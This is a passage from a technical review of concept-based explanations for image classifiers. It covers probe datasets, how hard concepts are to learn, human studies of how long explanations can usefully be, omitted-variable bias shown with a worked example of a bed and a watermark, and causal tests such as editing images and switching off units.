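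Ramaswamy and colleagues also retrained the network's last layer to reproduce the original network's predictions on each dataset. The retrained layer matched 63.7% of them on Pascal and 75.7% on ADE20K. They describe such figures as a strict upper bound on how much of the model a probe dataset can explain. But as with the similar test in ELUDE, the figures measure only how much can be learned from these images. Pascal had about 6,000 training images, or some 17 per scene, and ADE20K had about twice as many. The gap between the datasets may therefore reflect their size as well as their resemblance to Places365.

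Their advice is to choose probe images that resemble the network's training data. Few datasets have concept labels, so researchers often have little choice.

### Concepts that are harder to learn than the class

Explaining "bathroom" by "toilet" suggests that the network recognises toilets and uses them to recognise bathrooms. Ramaswamy and colleagues doubt that it does so if toilets are harder to learn than bathrooms. They measured how hard a concept is to learn by training a linear classifier to detect it from the activations of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. For scenes, they used the accuracy of the scene classifier.

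The measure is normalised average precision. Precision is the share of selected images that show the concept, and average precision summarises it over all cutoffs. An equally good classifier has lower precision on a rare concept than on a common one, so the normalised version treats every concept as equally rare, here one image in 365. This makes the values low even for useful classifiers. At this frequency, a classifier that finds 80% of toilets and wrongly flags 1% of other images has a precision of 0.8 / (0.8 + 364 × 0.01), or 18%.

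The median was 7.6% for Broden's concepts and 37.5% for the scenes. For birds, it was 2.3% for the attributes and 65.9% for the species. Ramaswamy and colleagues then took ten random scenes and the five concepts with the largest weights for each in Interpretable Basis Decomposition. All ten scenes had at least one concept that was harder to learn than the scene. Three of them show the range:

| Scene | Concepts in its explanation |
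|---|---|
| Bathroom (43.3%) | toilet (39.9%), shower (18.8%), countertop (12.6%), bathtub (11.1%), screen door (9.6%) |
| Kitchen (33.9%) | work surface (24.8%), stove (18.2%), cabinet (10.3%), refrigerator (8.8%), doorframe (2.8%) |
| Art gallery (27.4%) | binder (42.6%), drawing (10.8%), painting (10.5%), frame (2.5%), sculpture (0.7%) |

They conclude that an explanation can be correct only if its concepts are easy to learn, and recommend using only concepts that are easier to learn than the class. In this table, the rule would leave no concepts for the bathroom. For the art gallery, it would keep "binder" and remove "painting" and "sculpture".

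A network can also use concepts that are hard to learn, by combining several weak signals, so the difficulty of learning a concept is not enough to show that the network ignores it. Suppose that a toilet, shower, bathtub, countertop and mirror are in every bathroom and nowhere else, and that a network correctly judges whether each one is present 75% of the time, with independent errors. If it predicts "bathroom" whenever it detects at least three, it is right about 90% of the time. The bathroom is then easier to recognise than any of the five objects, even though the network relies only on those objects.

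The comparison also favours the classes because the scene classifier adjusted all its layers to recognise scenes, whereas each concept got one linear classifier on fixed activations, sometimes with little more than ten positive examples. Ramaswamy and colleagues found no significant difference when they used activations from a Places365 network instead, but the difference in training remained. For birds, the labels may partly explain the result. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, point out that the labels describe the species, so a bird photographed from behind can still be labelled as having a striped breast.

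Still, poor detection can mean that an explanation is wrong. In *Clarity*, Panousis and Marcos (2026) used CLIP to score 312 attributes in photographs of birds. The average area under the ROC curve was 0.54 or 0.57, depending on the version of CLIP, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Yet a classifier built on these scores identified up to 83.2% of the birds, which it is very unlikely to have done by recognising the named attributes.

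A concept that is hard to learn may therefore be one of many weak signals, or the network may not detect it at all, and learnability can't distinguish the two cases. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) proposes a more direct check for bottlenecks that score small patches of an image, which is to test whether a concept's score is highest where a person would look for it.

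### How many concepts a reader can use

To find out how many concepts people can handle, Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Most of them saw a photograph with a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts and marked which were present. The page also showed explanations for four classes, with scores that changed as the participant marked concepts. The participant then chose the class they thought the network had predicted. The other 25 saw ten example images for each class instead of concepts.

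| Explanation | Median time per image | Concepts recognised | Network's output predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 11.6 seconds | none shown | 60.0% |

"Concepts recognised" is the share of the concepts in the photograph that participants marked as present. This share fell as the list of concepts grew, while participants predicted the output about equally well whatever the list's length, and hardly better than with example images. The difference of 4.8 percentage points between 8 concepts and the examples is well within chance, because its standard error is about 7.7 points (based on the reported standard deviations of 23.9 and 30.2 points, with 25 people in each group).

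The figures in the last column also measure different things. For the concept groups, the researchers used the class that scored highest after participants had marked the concepts, rather than the class participants chose. The 64.8% therefore measures how well people spot objects, because a computer did the reasoning. The researchers also used only photographs for which perfect marking led to the network's answer. On ordinary photographs, the explanation would sometimes be wrong, so the figure would probably be lower.

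Participants then saw how often explanations of 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts matched the network, and chose the length they preferred. Of these participants, 28% chose 8 concepts, 33% chose 16, 21% chose 32 and only 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues call 32 an upper bound, but this rests mainly on these preferences. Nobody had to mark a list of 64 concepts, and predictions were no worse with 32 than with 16. The participants also knew little about machine learning, and the researchers think that developers looking for faults in a model may accept longer explanations.

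### Thirty-seven concepts for a bedroom

The paper opens by explaining a "bedroom" prediction with 37 concepts, though only a few participants wanted that many. The seven largest weights by absolute value are +4.2 for a bed, −1.5 for a coffee table, +1.3 for sky, −1.3 for a sofa, −1.0 for a drinking glass, and −0.9 each for a television and a sconce. The other 30 are each at most 0.8 in absolute value, but together they make up 52% of the total absolute weight.

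Leaving out the concepts with smaller weights can change the result considerably. Suppose a photograph shows a bed, a chair, an armchair, paper, a table, a curtain and a wall. Only the bed has one of the seven largest weights, so the short explanation gives 4.2 points. The full explanation subtracts 0.8, 0.6, 0.5, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3 for the other six and gives 1.4. Fitting a new regression with only a few concepts would reduce this error, because the remaining weights could adjust, but the new regression would generally match the network less often than a longer one.

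The long explanation still covers the scene poorly. It contains only the bed, armchair and wall from the seven core concepts that Guan and colleagues list for a bedroom. The armchair and wall count against "bedroom", perhaps because they are at least as typical of living rooms and other rooms. Adding the cabinet, floor, nightstand and lamp would include all seven but lengthen the explanation to 41 concepts.

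A very small vocabulary may not be able to separate the classes. A classifier that receives only the presence or absence of six concepts can distinguish at most 64 combinations, too few for 365 scenes. It would need at least nine concepts, and many more in practice, because most combinations never occur in a real room.

### Grouping concepts or choosing them for each image

Grouping related concepts can shorten the list. In the bedroom explanation, the sofa, chair, armchair and ottoman all have negative weights, so a single entry for seats could replace all four. But blinds have a weight of +0.7 and curtains have a weight of −0.3, so a single entry for window coverings would hide the difference. WordNet or ConceptNet can help identify concepts that belong together, but the weights are needed to check whether the network treats them alike.

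Wang and Paschke's tree of classes also allows the full vocabulary to stay large, because the reader follows a path of short lists.

Panousis and Marcos instead select concepts separately for each image, partly in response to the findings of Ramaswamy and colleagues. Their model multiplies each concept score by 1 or 0, so each prediction uses only the concepts multiplied by 1. With concept detectors trained on human labels, their best version used about 11 of 312 attributes per bird image and identified 77.5% of the birds. On photographs from SUN, it used about 13 of 102 attributes per image and identified 56.4% of the scenes.

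These lists are short enough to read, but many entries are wrong. On average, 54% of the selected attributes for birds and 35% of those for scenes were present according to the labels. Accuracy over all attributes was still about 90% in both cases because, as with Grounding DINO's labels, it counts the many attributes correctly left out.

The switches also create a new gap in the explanation. The model sets them from CLIP's full representation of the image, not from the concept scores, so the choice of concepts can carry information about the class. A reader can see that the model selected "desk" but not what in the image led to that selection.

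Panousis and Marcos showed each of 50 people the concepts selected for 30 images and asked whether the model's classification was probably right. Average trust in a model correlated strongly with their combined measure of short lists, correct concepts and class accuracy (0.97), and almost as strongly with the correctness of the concepts alone (0.94), but it correlated negatively with the model's accuracy. People therefore tended to trust models whose concepts looked correct, although these were not reliably the more accurate models.

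### Predicting the output from an explanation

One way to test whether readers understand an explanation is to ask them to predict the model's output. In a small comparison on text classifiers, *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) reports that people predicted the output correctly in 98.3% and 86.7% of cases on two datasets with its own explanations, and in 83.3% and 78.3% with those from ConceptSHAP. Participants saw an explanation of the same prediction they had to guess, which makes the task easier because an explanation can reveal the answer without teaching anything about the model.

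ConSim avoids this problem because its language models receive explanations only while learning about the classifier, not when predicting its output on new texts. With real class names, Poché and colleagues found no clear benefit from explanations. A language model can tell a surgeon's biography from a teacher's without help, so it may just classify the texts itself. When the researchers replaced the names with labels such as "Class_0", explanations clearly helped.

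In a replication, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) show that hiding the class names creates a different problem. They added a baseline in which each concept is the name of a class. It beat every real method, because an explanation that links "Class_0" to "surgeon" reveals what the label stands for, although it does not explain how the classifier recognises surgeons. A bedroom explanation consisting of the concept "bedroom" would succeed in the same way.

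With the real names visible, explanations again made little difference. For dentists, one method gave the concept "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor" and another "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth", yet both methods had an average score of 0.712 for that group of professions. Explanations helped most on a dataset of emotions that are easy to confuse, such as anger and annoyance. The replication used fairly small language models without step-by-step reasoning, so stronger models might make more use of explanations. Poché and colleagues recommend testing mainly on the classifier's errors, where a reader who merely solves the task will fail to predict the classifier's output.

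Rating an explanation is easier than using it to predict the model's behaviour, but the two tasks test different things. In *CBX-Bench* (2026), language models that accept images rate a bottleneck's top five concepts from 1 to 9, partly by whether the weights look plausible, but plausible weights can still misrepresent the model.

Bogani and colleagues tested whether concepts help people with the task itself. They used only six concepts, citing the earlier finding about long lists. In one study, 363 participants judged whether emails were fraudulent, and in another, 342 told apart two species of sparrow. The model was right on eight of every ten items.

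| Support | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and concepts that users can change | 83% | 83% |

Showing people the model's concepts as well as its answer did not significantly improve overall accuracy in either study. But on emails that the model got wrong, people who saw its concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only its answer. In the sparrow study, participants changed 33% of the concepts that the model had wrong and only 5% of those it had right. About a third of the participants who could change concepts never did. Those who did were right 86% of the time, significantly above the 79% for the model's answer alone, though they may also have been the more careful participants.

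## How an omitted concept distorts the explanation

A person can check every concept in an explanation and still not notice that one is missing. If the model relies on the missing concept, the explanation may attribute its effect to a listed concept and so give the reader a false belief about the model.

### From an omission to a false belief

The argument has five steps:

1. The model relies on a certain concept.
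2. The concept set lacks it.
3. A listed concept tends to occur in the same images.
4. The explanation method gives the listed concept the credit.
5. The reader concludes that the model relies on the listed concept.

Researchers can test computationally whether a method attributes a prediction to the wrong concept, but they need to study people to learn whether readers then draw the wrong conclusion. A study can therefore show that an explanation is distorted without showing that it misled anyone.

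Two concepts may occur together because of how people photograph rooms, but faulty labels can also link them. Schmalwasser and colleagues give the example of a labelling model that always predicts "sky" and "clouds" together. If the list omits "sky", "clouds" will stand in for it, even in photographs of a clear sky.

### The bed and the watermark

Suppose a classifier learned to recognise bedrooms from a hotel website that stamps a watermark on its bedroom pictures. It gives an image a bedroom score of 2 if the watermark is present and 0 if not, whether or not the image shows a bed. The concept set contains "bed" but not "watermark". Half of the probe images show a bed, and the watermark appears on 90% of the images with a bed and 10% of those without.

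Let x be 1 if the image contains a bed and 0 otherwise, and let z be 1 if it contains a watermark and 0 otherwise. The model's score is 2z. A regression on x alone predicts the average score for each value of x, which is 1.8 with a bed and 0.2 without, so its formula is 0.2 + 1.6x.

| Bed | Watermark | Share of images | Model's score | Score from the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 45% | 2 | 1.8 |
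| yes | no | 5% | 0 | 1.8 |
| no | yes | 5% | 2 | 0.2 |
| no | no | 45% | 0 | 0.2 |

The explanation gives the bed a weight of 1.6, although removing the bed from a photograph would not change the score. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) gives the general formula. If the score is α + β₁x + β₂z plus an error that averages zero for any x and z, a regression on x alone gives x the weight

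b₁ = β₁ + β₂ × Cov(x, z) / Var(x).

Here β₁ is 0 and β₂ is 2. The covariance is 0.45 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.20 and the variance of x is 0.25, so b₁ = 2 × 0.20 / 0.25 = 1.6. More images would not remove this error, because it comes from the correlation and not from chance.

This explanation scores well on the usual checks. The model's scores have a variance of 1 and the explanation's have a variance of 0.64, so the bed explains 64% of the variance. To calculate Yeh and colleagues' completeness score, suppose the true labels match the model's predictions on every image, so that the model's accuracy is 1, and chance accuracy is 0.5. Guessing "bedroom" whenever there is a bed is right 90% of the time, so completeness is (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8.

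Adding more objects to the concept set improves these figures further. Suppose "nightstand" and "pillow" also match the watermark in 90% of images, and that the mismatches for the three objects are independent. A majority vote among the objects is then right on 97.2% of images, which gives a completeness of 0.94. The regression gives each object a weight of 0.70 and explains 84% of the variance, even though the model ignores all three.

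Adding "watermark" to the list corrects the weights. The score is exactly 2z, so the regression gives the watermark a weight of 2 and the furniture zero. Without that concept, the explanation fails on photographs from other sources. It predicts a score of 1.8 for a bedroom with no watermark, but the actual score is 0.

TCAV can also give the bed false credit, depending on the example images. Suppose one activation, a₁, responds to beds, another, a₂, responds to watermarks, and the class score is 2a₂. If the example pictures of beds have no watermarks, the concept vector for "bed" can be (1, 0), and a step along it leaves the class score unchanged. If most of them have watermarks, the vector may be (0.8, 0.6), and each unit along it raises the class score by 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. TCAV counts only whether the class score rises, so "bed" would get the highest possible TCAV score, 1.0.

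### When the weights stay right, and when they change sign

An omitted concept does not bias the weights if it is uncorrelated with every listed concept. Suppose the score is x + 2z and the watermark appears equally often with and without a bed. The regression then gives the bed its correct weight of 1 but explains only 20% of the variance, so the reader can see that something is missing. When the watermark was correlated with the bed, the regression explained 64% but the bed's weight was entirely wrong, so a better fit doesn't mean more accurate weights.

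Omitting a concept can also reverse the sign of another concept's weight. Suppose a lamp raises the bedroom score by 1, a desk lowers it by 2, and a desk appears in 90% of the images with a lamp and 10% of those without. If the concept set lacks "desk", the lamp's weight becomes 1 − 2 × (0.9 − 0.1) = −0.6, so the lamp appears to lower the bedroom score.

Regression can miss a concept that is on the list if the model combines concepts. In the XOR example with a bed and a lamp, the average output is 0.5 with or without a bed, so the bed's weight is zero even though the model relies on it. Adding "lamp" to the list does not help, because its weight is also zero. The regression needs a term for the combination of bed and lamp.

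Adding a concept can even make the weights worse. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* mentions that including a common effect of two other variables can bias a causal analysis. Suppose a utility-room score is 2 when a tap is visible and 0 otherwise, and that half of the images show a tap and half show a lamp, independently of each other. If the concept list includes "lamp" but not "tap", "lamp" correctly gets a weight of zero. Now suppose the list also includes "metal", which is present exactly when there is a tap or a lamp. Among the images with metal, those without a lamp must have a tap and score 2, while those with a lamp score 1 on average. The regression therefore gives "metal" a weight of 2 and "lamp" a weight of −1, although the model ignores lamps.

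The omitted concept doesn't need to be strongly correlated with the listed ones either. Piratla, Heo and colleagues (2023), in *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty-Aware*, analyse a list of two concepts that are almost irrelevant to the output. The output is the activation along a direction u, and each concept score is a mixture of u and an unrelated direction v:

c₁ = β₁u + (1 − β₁)v

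c₂ = β₂u + (1 − β₂)v

If β₁ is 0.02 and β₂ is 0.01, both concepts consist almost entirely of v, but ordinary regression gives them large weights because the output equals 99c₁ − 98c₂. The two contributions nearly cancel, leaving the output as a small remainder. This distortion is a theoretical result that applies when listed concepts are almost duplicates of each other.

Piratla and colleagues propose U-ACE, a regression that shrinks the weights of concepts whose scores are uncertain. In the same example, it gives both concepts weights of at most about 0.01. But this does not solve the watermark problem, because if the network recognises beds well, the bed's score has little uncertainty, and U-ACE would probably leave much of the bed's false weight in place.

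### Why accounting for the remainder does not correct the weights

According to *MCCE* (2024), methods that estimate the causal effects of concepts usually assume that the dataset records every relevant concept. *MCCE* adds pseudo-concepts to stand in for the missing ones and makes them orthogonal to the observed concepts, which means the two sets are uncorrelated if the data are centred.

In a plain linear regression, an uncorrelated addition improves the fit but cannot change the weights already there. The part of the watermark that is uncorrelated with the bed is z − 0.1 − 0.8x, and

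2z = 0.2 + 1.6x + 2(z − 0.1 − 0.8x).

The right-hand side reproduces the model's score exactly but still gives the bed a weight of 1.6. If MCCE's linear model works this way, it can account for the missing information and still give the bed false credit.

The same problem affects methods that fit the named concepts first and use a residual for the rest, as ELUDE does. In the watermark example, such a method would attribute 64% of the variance to the bed and 36% to the residual, when the correct shares are zero and 100%. The 36% residual shows that the list is incomplete, but not that the bed's weight is wrong.

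### Confounded concept labels

An unrecorded factor can also distort the concept scores themselves. *Debiasing Concept-based Explanations with Causal Analysis* (Bahadori and Heckerman, 2020) studies hidden factors that affect both the image and its concept labels but have nothing to do with the class. One photograph in the paper shows a pelagic cormorant, a species whose back is rarely green. The colours and reflections in the picture led the annotator to mark "green back" as definitely present, with a score of 1.0, although the average for the species is 0.12.

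The correction replaces each concept label with its average over the image's class. It then trains a network to predict these averages from the images, and a classifier to predict the class from the network's output. Averaging removes the effect of lighting, assuming lighting is independent of species. For the cormorant, the corrected score for "green back" was 0.11.

On artificial data with known concepts, the uncorrected method remained biased no matter how many examples it had, while the correction brought the scores closer to the true concepts. On photographs of 200 bird species, the correction raised the share of photographs with the correct species among the top five predictions from 39.5% to 49.3%. Bahadori and Heckerman also removed the concepts that each method ranked as least important and retrained the classifier. Accuracy fell less, relative to its starting point, with the corrected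 method.

No people took part, so these results concern distortion in the explanations rather than its effect on people. They are weaker evidence about real photographs than about the artificial data. A class average contains information about the class, so a network trained to predict class averages should help to identify the species even if it is no better at recognising any attribute. It would also tend to miss a green back on an unusual cormorant.

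This case also differs from the watermark, because the hidden factor is unrelated to the class and distorts the concept scores. The watermark is correlated with the class and the model relies on it, so the bed's weight is wrong even if the network detects every bed. Bahadori and Heckerman allow for incomplete concept sets, but they deliberately send as much predictive information as possible through the concepts before fitting a residual. If a listed concept is correlated with an omitted one, this order attributes the predictive information they share to the listed concept.

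### Cues that nobody thought to test for

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted cues in training images so that they knew what the models relied on. The images were x-rays of hands, x-rays of knees, and photographs of dogs. The cue was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background, and appeared in only one class. For the hand x-rays, where the model estimated the age group of the bones, that class was "pre-puberty".

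To confirm that a model relied on the cue, they added it to images that the model had placed in other classes and counted how many the model then reclassified into the cue's class. They called a model spurious if more than 85% moved, and normal if fewer than 10% moved for every cue and class.

For the hand x-rays, they computed TCAV scores for six features that radiologists examine, including the finger joints and the wrist. When they also tested the tag or the stripes as a concept, TCAV revealed that the model relied on it. Testing the blur as a concept did not reliably reveal the model's reliance on it. When they tested only the six medical concepts, a statistical test found no difference between the scores of the spurious and normal models. The test may have missed a small difference, but a user would normally have even less evidence, with no normal model for comparison.

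In this case, the explanation fails to reveal the cue but does not give false credit. This is expected when concepts are uncorrelated, since a hand x-ray shows the joints and wrist with or without a tag. Heatmaps of important pixels did give false credit, because they often highlighted a tag the model did not rely on.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine learning model. Only some participants were warned about possible spurious cues. The table gives the median ratings for the model that relied on such a cue.

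| What participants saw | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| TCAV scores | 3 | 2 |
| Heatmaps | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |

The explanations made people who had no warning more cautious, but not enough to reject the model. Only people who had both the warning and the TCAV scores rejected it. The study shows that people can miss a fault when they see an explanation, but the ratings don't show what they thought the model relied on, so it is unclear whether the explanation gave them a false belief.

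*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to measure whether explanations can reveal unknown cues, and argues that some methods may be effective. It evaluates the explanation methods, so it also doesn't show what readers would believe.

### Reproducing the output with the wrong concept

Checking whether an explanation reproduces the model's output might reveal that the explanation is false. Kumar and Ahuja's *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* develops such a check, called SURF. It predicts each class score by multiplying each concept score by its importance in the explanation and summing the products. SURF then reports two errors over all classes. One is the mean absolute difference between the predicted and actual class scores. The other is half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and actual class probabilities, which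 ranges from 0 (identical) to 1.

Kumar and Ahuja tested SURF and two earlier measures on explanations of known quality. They used the weights of the network's own last layer as a perfect explanation. They then randomized the importances, and finally the concept vectors as well. Each cell shows how often the explanation's top class matched the network's, followed by the error in the probabilities.

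| Explanation | ICE's measure | Yeh and colleagues' measure | SURF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100%, 0.000 | 9.0%, 0.865 | 100%, 0.000 |
| Random importances | 100%, 0.000 | 9.0%, 0.865 | 97.5%, 0.862 |
| Random concepts and importances | 3.3%, 0.882 | 97.6%, 0.125 | 1.3%, 0.883 |

The two earlier measures do not use the importances, so they cannot detect when an explanation attributes a prediction to the wrong listed concept. The 9.0% for the perfect explanation is probably because the mapping was not trained successfully, since a mapping that recovers the network's predictions exists in this case.

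Kumar and Ahuja then used SURF to compare seven methods that find their own concepts, with five concepts per class. On a dataset of 101 kinds of object, the sparse autoencoder had the smallest error in the probabilities, 0.195. ICE matched the network's top class on 98.9% of images but had an error of 0.628. When the methods found more concepts, four of them improved only slightly or got worse.

These explanations are distorted in that they do not reproduce the model's output. The study did not test people. Kumar and Ahuja mention that a fixed vocabulary may bias an explanation, but they did not test this because none of the seven methods uses one.

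SURF can also rank a false explanation above an accurate one, because it measures how well an explanation predicts the model's output, not whether the model relies on the concepts. In the watermark example, with the constant term included, the false explanation gives weight to the bed and has a mean absolute error of 0.36. An accurate explanation would give the bed zero weight. With the watermark missing from the concept set, it could only predict the same score for every image, and its error would be 1.

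### Removing a known concept

The most direct way to test the argument would be to remove a concept that the model is known to rely on and measure how the weights of the other concepts change. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this for a vision model. Espinosa Zarlenga came closest by varying the number of bird concepts in bottleneck models, but he measured the effect on accuracy, not whether the importance of the omitted concepts was attributed to the remaining ones.

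Part of the test would be easy to run on an existing explanation. In the 37-concept explanation of "bedroom" by Ramaswamy and colleagues, "bed" has a weight of +4.2. Researchers could delete "bed" and refit the regression. In ordinary regression, each remaining weight would change by 4.2 times that concept's weight in a second regression, which predicts "bed" from the other concepts. If "nightstand" had a weight of 0.5 in the second regression, its weight in the bedroom explanation would rise by 2.1. These changes would be only approximate here because such explanations are fitted with a penalty that keeps them short.

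This would show how importance shifts between concepts, but not which weights were correct. To find that out, researchers need to add a cue to the images themselves. Piratla and colleagues pasted the letter U or Z into photographs of cars and planes and varied how often each letter appeared with each class. With both letters in the concept list, the importance of "U" for the class "car" changed in the expected direction. Repeating the experiment without the letters in the list would show whether car-related concepts took over their importance. Researchers could then show the two explanations to separate groups of people and ask what the model relies on, to test whether the misplaced importance misleads anyone.

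### Why commonsense lists are exposed

People do not associate watermarks with bedrooms, so a list of a bedroom's contents from ConceptNet is unlikely to include them. A language model asked for the most important features of a bedroom is also unlikely to mention them. Guan and colleagues' scoping core concepts would leave out watermarks too, since these concepts include only what ConceptNet links to the scene.

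An explanation based on such a list is likely to attribute the watermark's effect to the concepts that remain. A cue is useful to a classifier because it tends to occur with the class, and people list "bed" for the same reason. If the bed and the watermark each match the class in 95% of images, with independent exceptions, they match each other in 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of images, which is close to the correlation in the worked example. The missing "bed" in Guan and colleagues' misclassified photograph is a different problem, because "bed" was on the list of core concepts and its absence was easy to see.

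When an explanation wrongly credits a bed, the error is also hard to notice, because a reader who sees "bed" as the main concept for "bedroom" has no reason to doubt it. By contrast, a reader would recognise the mistake in one of Piratla and colleagues' comparisons, where an existing method put "towel rack" among the ten most important concepts for "coast". Yeh and colleagues warn that concepts suggested by people may encode confirmation bias.

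Expert lists have the same limitation. Adebayo and colleagues cite a model for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner, which would not be on a list of features radiologists look for in a bone.

A vocabulary can include unexpected cues if it comes from people who looked for them. Piratla and colleagues took 2,020 words from the notes of annotators who had searched for irrelevant cues in ImageNet, such as a door in pictures of doormats. They tested their method, U-ACE, on 40 classes with at least one known cue. It ranked the cue among the top 10 concepts for 25 classes and among the top 50 for 36. Most readers would not read all 50 concepts, so some of these cues could still go unnoticed.

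Adebayo and colleagues point out that ACE, a method that finds its own concepts, could find a hospital tag because the tag forms its own image segment. They do not expect ACE to find a blurred background.

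## Testing what the model relies on by changing concepts

A regression attributes the watermark's effect to the bed because the two usually appear in the same photographs. To separate their effects, researchers have to change one without changing the other. They can do this by editing the image, switching off units in the network, or removing a concept vector from the activations. None of these methods changes only the intended concept, and the unintended changes can also affect the output.

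### Adding or removing an object in the image

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the causal concept effect of a concept C on a classifier f as

CaCE = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)].

Here do(C = 1) means adding the concept to every image I, and do(C = 0) means removing it, with everything else unchanged. The effect is the difference between the model's average outputs in the two cases.

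In the watermark example, the average score is 1 whether a researcher adds a bed to every image or removes every bed, so the bed's effect is 0. The watermark's effect is 2. Comparing unaltered images with and without beds wrongly credits the bed with 1.6, as the regression did.

Goyal and colleagues tried this on photographs of bathrooms and showers. They pasted a cut-out object, such as a dog, into some of them and trained a classifier to tell the two scenes apart. Because they controlled the pasting, they could run the classifier on every test photograph with and without the object and measure the object's true effect on the "bathroom" output, which ranges from 0 to 1.

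| Bathrooms / showers with the object | True effect | Estimate from generated images | Difference without intervention | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| 99% / 50% | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.94 |
| 95% / 5% | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| 99% / 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

The comparison without intervention overstated the effect every time. TCAV scores are on a different scale from the effects, so a score of 1.00 beside an effect of 0.69 isn't necessarily an error. A test with coloured bars gives clearer evidence against TCAV. The classifier had to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones and ignored their colour, so the true effect of colour was 0.00. TCAV gave colour a score of 0.76, where 0.5 would mean no effect.

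The researchers chose bathrooms and showers because the two are easy to confuse. When the scenes were easier to tell apart, the classifiers learned to ignore the object. A strong correlation in the training images therefore doesn't prove that a model relies on a concept.

An average effect of zero doesn't prove that the model ignores the concept either. In the XOR example, the bed has opposite effects with and without a lamp, and these cancel out in the average. Looking at the effect in each image would reveal this.

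### What else an edit changes

Most concepts are harder to add to an image or remove from it than a pasted dog, so Goyal and colleagues trained a generative network to produce pairs of images that differ only in the concept. The network learns from the same photographs as the classifier, so it can pick up the same correlations and add a car when it is meant to add a bicycle. The estimates in the table are close to the true effects, but a second version of the method, which starts from a real photograph, estimated an effect of 0.35 when the true effect was 0.69.

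The definition also assumes that one concept can change while all others stay the same. But removing a bedside lamp from an image means deciding whether to remove its light from the wall too. According to *BeyondMasks* (2026), which covers object removal in video, the result should look as if the object had never been there, without its reflections or its effect on the lighting. If the light stays, the network may respond to it as it would to a lamp, and the test would then understate the lamp's effect. If the whole room gets darker, the test may attribute the effect of the lost brightness to the lamp.

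Filling in the area where an object was removed can also affect the score. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) notes that conventional inpainting models, which fill a gap to match its surroundings, often leave artefacts when the gap is large or objects overlap. A bed is large and usually has pillows on it and a nightstand in front of it. If the score drops after the bed is removed, the cause may be the missing bed or a smeared patch of floor.

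In *Inference Dynamics*, Wang and Lu (2026) discard edited images if the removal failed, if other content changed substantially or if artefacts are obvious. A network may still respond to artefacts that people don't notice. An edit of the same size elsewhere in the photograph would show how much of the drop comes from editing alone.

### Switching off units

Researchers can set some of the network's units to zero instead of editing the image. An early study, *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), found that single units matter little overall but a lot for certain classes.

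Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, applied this to a VGG-16 trained on Places365. For each scene, they ranked the 512 units of the last convolutional layer by how much accuracy fell when they switched off that unit alone. They ranked the units using training images and ran the final test on different images, without retraining the network. The four most important units for "ski resort" detected snow, mountains, houses and trees.

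| Units switched off | Ski resort against all other scenes (chance 50%) | All 365 scenes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | not reported |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The other scenes gave similar results. Switching off a scene's 20 most important units reduced its accuracy to 53.0% on average, close to chance. Unlike the test that used core concepts to choose which neurons to disable, this one included images of every class, so accuracy could have risen or fallen.

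The test shows that the network needs these units to recognise ski resorts, but not that it needs snow. The researchers chose the units by how much switching them off hurt recognition and looked up their names afterwards, and a unit named "snow" may also respond to clouds or white walls. The network also uses these units to recognise other scenes. Switching them off lowered overall accuracy by 0.7 percentage points, but failing on every ski resort would lower it by at most 0.27 points if each scene has the same number of test images. The 2020 study also found that the units most important to many scenes match named concepts best, so the units with the clearest names are probably the hardest to switch off without affecting other scenes.

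Setting units to zero can also create activations that no photograph would produce, such as a snowy slope on which every snow unit is silent. Wang and Lu avoid this by taking the replacement values from the same image with the object edited out. At each layer, they replace only the activations at the object's position and measure how much of the object's effect disappears:

W = (original score − score after replacement) / (original score − score of the edited image).

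Suppose the bedroom score is 5 with the bed and 1 without it. If replacing the bed's activations in an early layer lowers the score to 1.4, W is 3.6/4, or 0.9. If the same replacement in a late layer lowers it only to 4.6, W is 0.1. Wang and Lu found that W was also lower in later layers across several datasets and networks. In later layers, information about an object has spread beyond its original position, so a test there could wrongly suggest that the model ignores the bed.

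### Removing a concept vector from the activations

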